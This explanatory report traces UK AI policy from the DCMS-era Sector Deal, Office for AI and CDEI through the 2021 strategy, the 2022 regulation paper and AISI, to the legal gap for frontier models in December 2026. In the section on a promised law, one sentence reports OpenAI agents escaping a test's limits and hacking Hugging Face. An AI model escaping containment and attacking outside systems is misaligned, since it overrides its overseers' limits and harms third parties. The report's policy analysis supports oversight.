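# UK AI policy under DCMS, 2017–2023, and its legacy for the frontier AI safety push

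## Who ran UK AI policy from 2017 to early 2023

Between 2017 and early 2023 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) ran much of the British government's policy on artificial intelligence (AI), partly on its own and partly with the business department. The policy then changed direction quickly. During 2023 ministers set up a team to study the most advanced AI models, held an international summit on their risks at Bletchley Park and founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI). What did this second effort take from the first, and where did it break with it? The way to find out is to look for people, money, legal powers and policy text that passed from the old bodies to the new ones. The main dates are these:

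- October 2017: Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, an AI executive, publish a review of the British AI industry.
- April 2018: the government responds with an AI Sector Deal and sets up the Office for AI to deliver it.
- November 2018: ministers appoint the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI).
- May 2019: ministers name the members of the AI Council.
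- September 2021: the government publishes a ten-year plan, the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021).
- July 2022: the government publishes a paper on how to regulate AI.
- February 2023: AI policy passes to a new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).
- April 2023: the government announces the Foundation Model Taskforce, which it renames the Frontier AI Taskforce in September.
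- November 2023: Britain hosts the Bletchley summit, and AISI succeeds the Taskforce.

The DCMS of these years is a different department from today's DCMS. The old DCMS lost its digital brief in 2023, and the government revived the name in its July 2026 reorganisation, as Computer Weekly reported.

Some vocabulary changed along with the institutions. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on very broad data and has many different uses. Researchers at Stanford University coined that phrase only in 2021, three years after the Sector Deal. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks.

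Assurance and evaluation are also easy to confuse. Assurance covers the checks, audits and certificates that third parties use to establish whether an AI system deserves trust. Evaluation is direct technical testing of what a model can do and how it behaves. An auditor may use evaluations as evidence, but could also certify a company after looking only at how it manages risk.

### The review and the Sector Deal

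DCMS and the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) asked Hall and Pesenti to report on the potential of AI in Britain. They made recommendations on data, skills, research and adoption, according to *AI in the UK* (2020), an overview by the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethical standards. Their review treated AI as an industry that had too few trained people and too little usable data, and whose technology too few firms were using. A month after the review was published, ministers made AI and data one of four "Grand Challenges" in their Industrial Strategy. In April 2018 the government published the *AI Sector Deal*, an agreement with companies and universities to carry out Hall and Pesenti's proposals.

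The deal was worth up to £950 million, which ministers described in speeches as "nearly £1 billion". Up to £603 million was new money from government, industry and universities, and up to £342 million came from existing budgets. The deal included £300 million of research grants for data science and AI, £93 million for robots that work in places such as nuclear sites and deep mines, and up to £20 million for AI in services such as law and insurance. The robotics programme's safety aim was to protect the workers whom the robots would replace or assist.

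### Why "DCMS-era" is shorthand

While the deal was in preparation, DCMS also took over data policy. On 29 March 2018 the prime minister, Theresa May (2018), announced that data sharing, data ethics, open data and data governance would move to DCMS from the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government, on 1 April. She said the aim was to bring together data policy for government and for the wider economy. DCMS was therefore in charge of data ethics when it set up the CDEI later that year.

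DCMS ran AI policy jointly with BEIS. The departments shared the Office for AI, and both secretaries of state signed the Sector Deal. "DCMS-era" is therefore shorthand for a joint arrangement in which DCMS held the larger share of the ethics and data work. In the UK government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), ministers still described responsibility for AI policy as split between the two departments, while the Cabinet Office oversaw the government's own use of AI. The Lords had asked for a Cabinet committee to provide high-level direction for this work. Ministers replied that shared responsibility helped to spread the benefits of AI, and left the question of a committee to a future strategy.

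### The Office for AI

DCMS and BEIS began recruiting for the Office for AI in early 2018. They wanted a head at deputy director level, on £65,000 to £80,000 a year, according to Computer Weekly's *Government bulks up on AI personnel*. That is the lowest grade of the senior civil service, and probably too junior to make other departments act. Sana Khareghani, a civil servant and computer scientist, got the job in May, Research Professional News reported.

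Khareghani's office had to deliver the Sector Deal, agree a measure of success for each part of it and act as secretariat to the AI Council. The digital minister called it a "central hub of policy expertise" in *Margot James' speech at the Government Innovation Conference*. In the UK government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), ministers also gave the office the mission of driving "responsible and innovative uptake" of AI for everyone's benefit. The emphasis was on uptake. The office could convene, commission and recommend, but it had no right to test a company's model and no power to issue binding rules.

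Much of what the office produced was training. With universities and other partners, it worked on 1,000 new PhDs at 16 centres, industry-funded masters courses, and 2,500 places on conversion courses for graduates of other subjects, with 1,000 scholarships for people from underrepresented groups. It also worked with the Open Data Institute, a non-profit, on "data trusts", legal structures in which an independent steward looks after data that several parties want to use. The UK government's one-year progress report, *AI Sector Deal* (2019), lists three pilots, on the illegal wildlife trade, food waste, and public services in the London borough of Greenwich. The office also wrote guidance on AI for public bodies with the Government Digital Service and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI.

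### The AI Council

Ministers had planned for the AI Council to first meet in the second quarter of 2018, but they did not name its members until May 2019, in the UK government's *Leading experts appointed to AI Council to supercharge the UK's artificial intelligence*. The chair was Tabitha Goldstaub, an entrepreneur who ran a large AI festival, and the 21 other members came from universities, public bodies and companies such as Ocado and Mastercard. They included Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind; Chris Bishop, who directed Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge; and Marc Warner, who ran the AI consultancy Faculty.

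The AI Council knew about the leading laboratories through members such as Suleyman and Bishop, but the government initially asked it to focus on data and ethics, adoption, skills, and diversity. Margot James called the Council the government's "way in" to industry. The Council's own aims included horizon scanning for new AI technologies and work on public perception. It was a committee of outside experts with no basis in statute, so it could only advise.

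The AI Council's main output was its *AI Roadmap* of January 2021, which drew on more than 100 experts besides the members. The 16 recommendations covered research; skills and diversity; data, infrastructure and public trust; and adoption. The Council had a fair amount of influence for a body with no powers. Above all it wanted a national AI strategy that would set priorities and dates, and the government published one eight months later.

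### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

The CDEI was the body most concerned with harm. The chancellor announced it in the autumn 2017 Budget, some months before the Sector Deal, and the DMA, a marketing trade body, later reported that the government had provided £9 million to create it. Its terms of reference were to analyse and anticipate risks and opportunities, agree best practice and advise the government. Legally it was an advisory committee of DCMS, staffed by DCMS civil servants, and its chair had to agree each year's programme with the Secretary of State. Ministers committed to answering its substantive recommendations within six months and promised to put it on a statutory footing, which would have protected its independence in law.

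In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Work of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2019), the CDEI's first chair, Roger Taylor, gives the clearest account of how little power it had. Taylor had £2.5 million for the next 12 months and worked two or three days a week. Darren Jones, a Labour MP, asked what powers the CDEI would have if the Department for Work and Pensions refused to cooperate. Taylor answered that it could only say publicly that the department had refused. Jones then described a group of academics who had reviewed a police force's predictive software and received a document with nearly everything blacked out, because the suppliers considered their algorithms commercially sensitive. Taylor agreed that the CDEI would have to work through regulators that could demand such information, such as the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces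 data protection law.

Taylor thought that a statutory footing would make no practical difference to the board's independence, and suggested that the CDEI should test the voluntary model before asking for powers, which it never received. In September 2021 the minister for media and data, John Whittingdale (2021), in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, told Parliament that the existing status was adequate. The CDEI would now concentrate on putting the government's data and AI policy into practice, and would no longer report to Parliament separately from DCMS. It also stayed small, with the equivalent of 29.9 full-time staff at the end of the 2022–23 financial year, according to Murray (2025) in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*.

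On paper, the body could have worked on the dangers of much more capable AI. Its terms of reference included horizon scanning, and ministers had named longer-term challenges as one possible reason for taking on a project. Taylor chose not to, and told the MPs that the remit was "not focused on the very long-term issues" but on the short to medium term, where there was a real risk of harm or of missed opportunities. That choice was easy to defend in 2019, when the body had £2.5 million to spend and police forces were already using algorithms.

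The first two large reviews followed from it, one on online targeting (the use of detailed personal information to decide what people see) and the other on algorithmic bias. The bias review started from the observation that employers were already using AI to sort CVs with less scrutiny than the same technology would meet in criminal justice. Taylor wanted a common method across sectors for deciding what evidence an organisation should produce about bias, which analyses it should run and whom it should consult. The finished report covered significant decisions about individuals and made recommendations for government, regulators and industry. Taylor had also promised the MPs an overview of risks and opportunities across the economy. This became the AI Barometer, first published in 2020, in which the CDEI surveyed AI sector by sector, from criminal justice to health and financial services.

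### Who would do the checking

In December 2021, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* proposed relying mostly on a market of independent assurance providers to check AI systems. It drew an analogy with food, aviation and financial reporting, where people rely on inspections they could not carry out themselves. According to the roadmap, anyone deciding whether to rely on an AI system faces an information problem, because good evidence about the system is hard to get and judge, and a communication problem, because the evidence has to reach them in a form they can use. Assurance providers would sell services to address both problems.

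Professional services firms and start-ups would therefore do most of the checking, through audits, impact assessments and certification, with public sector assurance bodies alongside them. The CDEI set out six areas for action:

- demand for assurance from the companies that build, sell and use AI
- a competitive market of providers
- common standards for measuring and managing risk
- a profession with its own accreditation, to check the checkers
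- regulators who write requirements that an auditor can test
- independent researchers with better access to companies' systems

It hoped to have all this working within five years, by December 2026. Its model was the cyber security industry, which employed 43,000 full-time workers in 2019 and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy.

The state did some of the checking itself. ICO investigators, for example, already assessed whether organisations' use of AI complied with data protection law. But the plan gave no government body the task of evaluating the most capable models. The CDEI expected auditors to ask whether a system was robust, accurate, secure, lawful and free from unacceptable bias. Those are good questions about a tool that sorts CVs, but they are much harder to answer about a general-purpose model whose uses nobody has listed yet.

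### Trust as a condition of growth

The three bodies worked from a shared theory that growth would come from adopting AI, that adoption needed skills and data, and that people would hand over their data or accept automated decisions only if they trusted the organisations involved. Explaining why the CDEI existed, Margot James said, "Innovation with data requires public trust". The CDEI's own survey of businesses provided some evidence for the theory. Among businesses that did not yet use AI but planned to, over a fifth named uncertainty about regulation and legal responsibility as a barrier.

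Bias fits this picture because it harms people and also puts them off the technology. The risks that occupied ministers in 2023 fit less well, because a model that could help someone build a weapon would be dangerous however much the public trusted it. More courses, data trusts and audits of recruitment software would not reveal whether such a model existed. This criticism relies partly on hindsight, since the Office for AI and the CDEI took shape in 2018, when few people in any government were asking whether such models existed.

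### The move to DSIT

The joint arrangement ended in February 2023, when the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, created DSIT. Michelle Donelan became its Secretary of State and Sarah Munby its most senior official that month, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which questioned them later in the year. Donelan had been running DCMS and Munby had been the top civil servant at BEIS, so DSIT's leaders came from both departments in the old partnership.

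The units took longer to move. At the end of March, the Office for Artificial Intelligence (2023) said in a privacy notice for a survey on AI regulation that it was still moving and that DCMS remained responsible for the data it collected. The notice has the same sentence about responsible and innovative uptake that ministers had written for the office in 2018, but the office's job was now to oversee the National AI Strategy of 2021.

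## What the 2021 National AI Strategy promised on safety, and what followed

The government published the National AI Strategy in September 2021, and the Office for AI was still overseeing it in 2023. Nadine Dorries, the Secretary of State at DCMS, presented it to Parliament and signed the foreword with Kwasi Kwarteng, her counterpart at BEIS. They called it a ten-year plan to make Britain a "global AI superpower", and most of its content fits that description.

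The strategy had three pillars. One was investment in people, data, computing power and finance, which ministers saw as the resources AI companies and researchers compete for. Another was adoption across every sector and region, with health and net zero as the main public examples. The third, governance, covered the promised white paper on regulation, technical standards, the CDEI's assurance roadmap and, on a single page near the end, long-term risk.

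The summary table lists 39 actions, from new visa routes to a review of semiconductor supply chains. Two of them concern the dangers of more advanced AI. The strategy does use the phrase "frontier AI", but in its plans for a research programme, where the aim was to lead the world in developing it.

### The passages on AGI

"The longer term" takes up about half a page of the introduction. Ministers first warned about hype, noting that the promised breakthroughs had always stayed about 20 years away since the 1950s. They accepted that AGI might sound like science fiction, but added that worry about AI safety was not confined to the fringes of the field. The government would focus first on the economic and social effects of existing systems. It would also watch how the technology developed, "take seriously the possibility of AGI" and steer AI in a "peaceful, human-aligned direction".

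The other passage, "AI risk, safety, and long-term development", closes the governance chapter. In it, ministers went further and said they took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" AGI, meaning a system whose goals do not match those of the people it affects. They then moved straight on to deepfakes, misinformation from authoritarian states and attacks on infrastructure.

The passage's main commitment was that the Office for AI would coordinate work across government to assess long-term AI safety and risks accurately, including by evaluating the government's technical expertise and the value of research infrastructure. This is easier to check than whether a government takes a risk seriously. The rest of the passage mostly relies on work already under way elsewhere. A National Resilience Strategy would look at emerging technologies, powers over foreign investment would deal with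 "potentially concerning actors", and the new research programme would support safety through its emphasis on AI theory. Ministers attached no budget or headcount to any of these measures.

### Where the wording may have come from

Three months earlier, *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), written for the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, had urged the government to address extreme risks in its coming AI strategy. The contributors to the AI chapter were Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and Jade Leung, then a policy adviser at the AI company OpenAI. They argued that officials often talked about bias and transparency but spent very little on foreseeing the full range of risks that worried safety researchers.

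The report recommended spending £600,000 a year to track progress in AI, £1.5 million a year to bring technical experts into government, and £35 million a year on a pool of free computing power, to be shared between socially beneficial projects and research on safety, security and alignment. In the strategy, ministers made corresponding but uncosted promises to monitor progress more closely, evaluate technical expertise and consider the value of research infrastructure.

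The close overlap suggests that officials had read *Future Proof*. It does not prove who drafted the AGI sentences, and nobody in government seems to have said publicly who did. Ministers credited the AI Council, which had gathered evidence for the strategy through its roadmap and a survey with the Alan Turing Institute.

Safety researchers Toby Ord of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk welcomed the strategy in a joint statement. They commended the government for accepting a responsibility to anticipate and manage long-term risks, and offered to help. Ord was not a neutral judge, since the strategy resembled his own proposals. But he and Ó hÉigeartaigh also identified the strategy's weak point, which was that the government still had to fund its important commitments on horizon scanning, monitoring, safety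 research and computing power for academics in the next Spending Review.

### What the government had committed itself to

| Commitment | Deadline | Named owner |
|---|---|---|
| Set up medium- and long-term horizon scanning for AI safety | March 2022 | None, though the Office for AI was to coordinate risk assessment |
| Monitor AI progress more precisely and promptly | None | "The government" |
| Work with national security, defence and leading researchers on catastrophic risks | September 2022 "and beyond" | None |
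| Review Britain's needs for AI computing power | March 2022 | Office for AI and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder |

Ministers had promised a detailed implementation plan before the end of 2021. According to Rodden's slides presenting the strategy, the plan would follow the Spending Review and set out the level of investment in AI. The government published it in July 2022 as the *AI Action Plan*, the nearest thing to an official progress report.

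The plan lists £117 million for doctoral training centres, £200 million for secure access to health data and £8.5 million for research on AI ethics and regulation, but nothing for assessing long-term risk. It does not mention AGI or catastrophic risk. Where ministers wrote about safety, they meant medical devices, driverless vehicles and the armed forces' own use of AI.

### Horizon scanning

The governance pillar had eight actions due within six months. The Action Plan covers seven of them, including some that were running late, such as the white paper, but omits horizon scanning for AI safety.

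The most likely explanation for the omission is that there was little or nothing to report. Ministers were using the Action Plan to publicise everything they could, down to an updated crop map of England, and could easily have included a working safety function. Still, officials may have set up something internal, and the intelligence agencies were unlikely to publicise any work of their own. The CDEI also had horizon scanning in its terms of reference. Had the safety function started on time, it would have been running for eight months when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

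### Monitoring AI progress

The promise on monitoring was the vaguest of the four. Ministers wrote that a "more precise and timely approach" was critical and that the government would "work to" achieve one. *Future Proof* had made a much more specific proposal for developing measures of what AI could do and how it was affecting society, through either a new body inside the CDEI or the Alan Turing Institute, or a larger budget for the CDEI's existing monitoring.

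By July 2022 the government was collecting new baseline data on the size of the British AI sector. Such data can show how many AI companies there are and how fast they are growing, but not whether the newest models have become better at tasks such as writing malicious code. No published work from before mid-2023 shows the government tracking model capabilities of this kind under the strategy.

### Catastrophic risks

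The promise to work with the security services, the military and leading researchers was open-ended, so its absence from the Action Plan, published ten months after the strategy, matters less here. The stated aim also varied. In the summary table, it was to learn which public sector actions could "safely advance AI and mitigate catastrophic risks", but in the governance chapter it was to anticipate and prevent such risks.

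The Ministry of Defence did publish a *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in 2022. In it, the defence secretary, Ben Wallace, called the document a key element of the National AI Strategy. The defence strategy's main objectives were to make the armed forces "AI ready" and to adopt AI quickly and at scale. The ministry also published a policy on using AI safely and responsibly, and opened a Defence AI Centre. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, was writing internal rules for its use of AI.

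All of this concerns how the state should use AI. The risk that outsiders misuse a private company's general-purpose model, or that nobody can control it, is a different problem. The first public body with a clear brief for that problem was the Foundation Model Taskforce, which came 19 months after the strategy.

### From the compute review to Isambard-AI

The commitment on compute, meaning computing power far beyond that of everyday machines, went much better. Ministers had acknowledged in the strategy that Britain seemed to lag behind the United States, China, Japan and Germany, and that a gap was opening between large companies and academic researchers. This second gap matters for safety because researchers who cannot run large models have trouble studying them independently. The planned study, however, was about innovation, commercial use and deployment.

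The Alan Turing Institute led a review of the computing infrastructure that AI research needed, with UKRI's support. DCMS then started a broader one. The UK Government's *Future of Compute Review* (2022) went online on 13 June 2022, three months after the original deadline. According to ITPro's *UK gov to launch ten-year compute review*, Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, promoted the review, and its panel was to report to him and Dorries. Sunak had therefore publicly backed this part of the older programme before he hosted the Bletchley summit as prime minister.

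The panel, chaired by Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and vice president of research at Google, reported in March 2023, just after the move to DSIT. Its report, the UK Government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023), found that Britain had 1.3% of the world's computing capacity and none of the 25 fastest machines. The computing needs of the largest machine learning models had meanwhile grown by a factor of 10 billion in a decade. The panel's ten recommendations included an exascale computer, capable of a billion billion calculations a second, by 2026 and an AI Research Resource by the summer of 2023.

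The chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, confirmed investment in that month's Budget, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge AI expert delivers Future of Compute Review to the UK government*. The resource took longer than the panel had hoped. In September 2023 the government chose the University of Bristol to host the resource's largest machine, Isambard-AI, which came fully into service in July 2025. Ministers promised AISI priority access to the resource when they launched the institute, so the frontier safety effort did inherit something from the DCMS years, though nobody had designed it for that purpose.

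Safety researchers had tried to change the design. One submission to the review, *Future of compute review*, asked for more academic computing power, especially for work on AI safety and security and on beneficial uses. After the panel reported, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Anderljung worked, published *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, which criticised the review for lacking adequate plans for responsible use. GovAI wanted companies to report very large training runs and computing providers to check who their customers were. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience explained how the new resource itself could help, by requiring researchers who wanted a large share of the machines to first show responsible use or submit their systems to outside scrutiny.

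The AI Research Resource outlasted both DCMS's digital brief and the Conservative government. In the UK Government's *Expanding the AI Research Resource* (2025), officials asked how to increase its capacity twentyfold by 2030. In July 2025, technology minister Feryal Clark told Parliament that a £2 billion AI package running to 2029–30 would help pay for the expansion (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

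### Whether the AGI wording gave later officials a mandate

There is a reasonable case that the 2021 strategy influenced later work on AI safety. Two secretaries of state signed it and presented it to Parliament, which made it government policy. An official who wanted to spend time on AGI in 2022 could point to it when a sceptical manager asked why, and ministers who took up the subject in 2023 did not have to reverse anything their predecessors had said. This kind of influence happens in meetings and internal memos, so it may have left almost no public record.

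But the case lacks supporting evidence, because no later official document seems to cite the AGI passages as the authority for the Taskforce, the summit or AISI. In January 2026, Kanishka Narayan, another technology minister, said in answer to a parliamentary question that the possibility of AGI "must be taken seriously", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That is very close to the 2021 wording, but a minister could easily have used the phrase without having read the strategy. Narayan went on to describe AISI's work on chemical and biological weapons and on loss of control.

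The other reading, that the text was given no staff or budget, fits the public evidence much better, at least up to the spring of 2023. Cost cannot be the whole explanation. *Future Proof* had put the combined cost of progress tracking and technical experts at £2.1 million a year, while ministers were boasting of £2.3 billion of investment in AI since 2014. The compute review had named owners and a deadline, and universities, companies and the Treasury all wanted the result. The Office for AI, which had to coordinate the work on long-term risk, was a small unit that mainly promoted the use of AI.

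## The 2022 regulation paper and the question of a law for frontier models

On 18 July 2022 DCMS published *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*, a short paper written in preparation for the delayed white paper on regulation. The paper described the department's "emerging thinking" and gave readers ten weeks to send comments to the Office for AI. Its central idea has lasted longer than almost anything else DCMS wrote about AI, and ministers were still defending it in December 2026.

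### What DCMS proposed

Britain had no law specifically for AI. Data protection law, equality law and the rules on medical devices covered some uses, but businesses complained that this mix of rules was hard to follow. Two regulators might oversee the same use for the same reason, and some risks had no regulator.

DCMS started with the question of what to regulate, and declined to define AI. It thought a fixed definition would fail to capture the full range of applications and could hold back innovation. Having no boundaries was also unattractive, because the courts might then define AI case by case, perhaps differently in each sector. The department therefore named two core characteristics and left regulators to write more detailed definitions for their own fields:

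- **Adaptiveness:** a system learns patterns from data instead of following explicit instructions, so people often cannot explain its output.
- **Autonomy:** a system can make decisions without a person's express intent or continuous control, so it may be unclear who is responsible for them.

The next step was to regulate uses of AI and leave the technology itself alone. The department's reasoning was that the risk depends mainly on the context. A system that sorts holiday photographs can make mistakes that would be unacceptable in one that reads medical scans. To keep regulators roughly in line with each other, it proposed six principles, which built on those of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries:

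1. Ensure that AI is used safely.
2. Ensure that AI is technically secure and works as designed.
3. Make AI appropriately transparent and explainable.
4. Build considerations of fairness into AI.
5. Define which people or companies are legally responsible for AI.
6. Clarify how people can contest a decision or seek redress.

Existing regulators would decide what each principle meant in their sector, and when it mattered. DCMS suggested that a regulator might prohibit unexplainable decisions in settings such as tribunals, where people have a right to challenge the reasoning. But the principles would have no statutory force, and the department wanted regulators to consider guidance and voluntary measures first.

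The paper also told regulators to concentrate on "real, identifiable, unacceptable" levels of risk and to avoid controls on uses whose risk was low or "hypothetical". That advice suits frontier AI badly, because its gravest dangers were all still hypothetical in July 2022. The 2021 strategy had included passages on AGI, but the 2022 paper did not mention it, and brought up long-term risks only in a promise to consider how to do horizon scanning.

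### The contrast with the European Union

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, modelling it on product safety law, with a relatively fixed definition of AI and a central list of high-risk uses. DCMS objected that such a list would go out of date quickly, that similar-looking applications can carry very different risks, and that a central scheme would waste the expertise of sector regulators. It admitted that its own approach would be less uniform. Ministers also had a political motive, to show that Britain could regulate more nimbly outside the EU.

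The UK and EU approaches to the most capable models were closer in 2022 than this suggests, because the Commission's draft also sorted AI mainly by use. Unlike Britain, however, the EU had a bill in progress, and its legislators added duties on developers of general-purpose models before adopting the Act in 2024.

### The Lords committee of 2018

The idea of leaving AI to existing regulators was four years old by then. In April 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence concluded in its report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate", and that existing sector regulators were best placed to judge what their fields needed. The committee had reason to wait, because Europe's new data protection rules were about to take effect and seemed to address many of its witnesses' concerns.

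The peers had qualified their position with "at this stage" and warned that the extra work could be a substantial burden on regulators. They were writing before any company sold access to a large general-purpose language model. By 2022 that had changed. DCMS named three large models in a footnote (OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's LaMDA) but kept the Lords' position.

### One model in a hospital, a bank and a chatbot

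One of DCMS's case studies describes a start-up that builds a customer service product on a large language model and wants to expand into legal, financial and perhaps medical advice. DCMS identified the problem as the start-up's uncertainty about the cost of compliance and proposed clearer, better coordinated guidance from the regulators involved, but it did not ask who should check the underlying model.

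Suppose that an American company trains one foundation model and sells access to it in Britain. A medical supplier uses it in a tool that suggests diagnoses, a bank uses it to help decide who gets a loan, and a retailer puts it in a chatbot on its website. Under the 2022 scheme, responsibility would fall roughly like this:

| What needs checking | Who answers for it | What they would ask |
|---|---|---|
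| The diagnosis tool | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | Is this medical device acceptably safe, and does it work as intended? |
| The loan decisions | Financial Conduct Authority, with the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission | Does the bank treat customers fairly, handle their data lawfully and avoid discrimination? |
| The retailer's chatbot | ICO for personal data, Competition and Markets Authority for misleading claims | Does the retailer protect and inform its customers properly? |
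| The model's general capabilities | Nobody | |

If the same model could also give practical help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, the medical regulator would have no reason to look for this, because it has nothing to do with diagnosis. The financial regulator would have even less reason. Each can ask the firms it oversees for evidence about the model, but a bank or a medical supplier may know very little about how the American company trained and tested it. If the company changes the model, all three products may change at once, and each regulator would have to discover the consequences separately.

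Data protection law filled part of the gap. It already covered the use of personal data to train AI, so the ICO could investigate a developer on that ground. DCMS also said that the principles could apply to anyone in the AI lifecycle whose activities created a risk, which would include developers. But a regulator could apply them only within its existing remit, and regulators' powers varied, so that the ICO, for example, could fine companies but the equality commission could not.

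### From five principles to binding duties

DSIT published the full white paper in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, and changed very little of the policy text it had inherited from DCMS. The white paper merged the principles on safety and technical security, which left five: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The principles still had no statutory force, though ministers expected to introduce a duty later requiring regulators to have due regard to them.

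The discussion of foundation models was new. Ministers acknowledged that a few companies supplied models to many others, which made it hard to assign responsibility. They nevertheless called specific regulation premature and preferred to monitor developments. They raised the idea of tracking the computing power used to train large models, possibly with a legal duty to report models above a certain size. GovAI had asked for something similar in its response to the compute review. Ministers did not adopt the idea, and in April they announced the Taskforce, which needed no new law.

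DSIT went further in February 2024, in its response to comments on the white paper. It accepted that highly capable general-purpose systems did not fit neatly within any one regulator's remit, and that existing law often applied to the organisations deploying a system, such as a hospital or a bank, which might be badly placed to find or reduce the risks in it.

Ministers therefore considered binding duties on the developers of the most capable models. They expected every country to want such rules eventually, but would legislate only if existing powers and voluntary measures proved inadequate and they understood the risks well enough to target the law properly. In the meantime they gave regulators £10 million to build AI expertise. This was a sensible response to the skills shortage DCMS had noticed in 2022, but it did not address the missing remit.

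### Labour's promised law

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation of the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new Labour government's planned laws, included a promise to seek appropriate legislation but named no bill. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a law would follow in 2025 and make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding.

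No such law followed. Keir Starmer's government worked on compulsory testing before release, but the Guardian reported in September 2026 that this work had lapsed. Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, had earlier introduced a private member's bill to create an AI authority that would look for gaps between regulators. It passed the Lords in May 2024 and fell when Parliament was dissolved for the election.

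Pressure for a law grew again in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked in a letter of 4 September what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that members of the Lords wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. Kanishka Narayan, by then minister for AI with a seat in cabinet, would not commit to anything so specific. He told another committee chair, Liam Byrne, on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

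### The legal position in December 2026

Britain still has no law for frontier AI. The clearest recent official account is *Guardrails for growth*, which Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026. *Guardrails for growth* found that the country had no legislative framework for the safety and governance of frontier models, and identified ten gaps, including the lack of statutory powers to access a model, mandatory incident reporting, and powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The committee wants legislation to fill these gaps, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, but as a select committee it can only recommend this.

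The closest thing to a frontier AI law in progress is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would mainly protect essential services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. In October the bill was in the House of Lords. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament on 12 October that the government was considering how to strengthen it against AI-driven cyber attacks and loss of control, for instance through near-miss reporting. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) was equally tentative, and left the detail to be worked out with parliamentarians, technical experts and service operators.

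A week later the government tabled an amendment to help officials understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the clause much more broadly and thought it would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Both accounts could be right, since ministers often take a broad power for a narrow stated purpose. If Smith is right, the clause could become the first statutory basis for testing frontier models in Britain, even though the bill is about essential services. The committee still listed powers of access as missing a month after ministers tabled the clause.

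Ministers also differ in how they talk about legislation. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, said "We will legislate wherever necessary" but added that the government would not look to law alone. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, was much less enthusiastic about legislation in a BBC interview in early December, saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (quoted in Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Reynolds also rejected mandatory outside testing before release and said that Britain relied on sector-based oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026).

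That is essentially the policy of July 2022, but the main argument for it has changed. DCMS wanted light rules so that AI companies would start and grow in Britain. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Reynolds worried a British law could cut the country off from the newest foreign models.

### Whether the 2022 approach was a mistake

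The approach had advantages when DCMS chose it. Regulators could start work at once under existing powers, and several were doing so. It was also more flexible than a detailed statute, which would have been out of date within months if drafted in the summer of 2022, as the EU found when it had to rework its draft to cover general-purpose models. And without the threat of enforcement, companies may have been more willing to let government researchers see unreleased models and discuss their faults.

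Speed and flexibility are much stronger arguments against a long rulebook for every use of AI than against a short law that lets a public body examine the few most capable models before release. Such a law would not need a list of uses, or even a universal definition of AI. The argument from speed has also weakened because, more than four years later, the UK still has no law for the models themselves.

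AISI, the public body that tests models, relies on voluntary agreement and has no legal power to insist if a company refuses. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) said in November that AISI's access had been under threat. Narayan had told Parliament in October that ministers spent several weeks working with the laboratories and the American government to "retain access". They succeeded, which counts in favour of cooperation, but a legal right to access would not have depended on those talks.

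In the October speech, Narayan compared the present to 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws on child labour had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The minister argued that expertise matters as much as legislation. The comparison also works against the government, because the four factory inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills, whereas AISI has far more experts but no right of entry.

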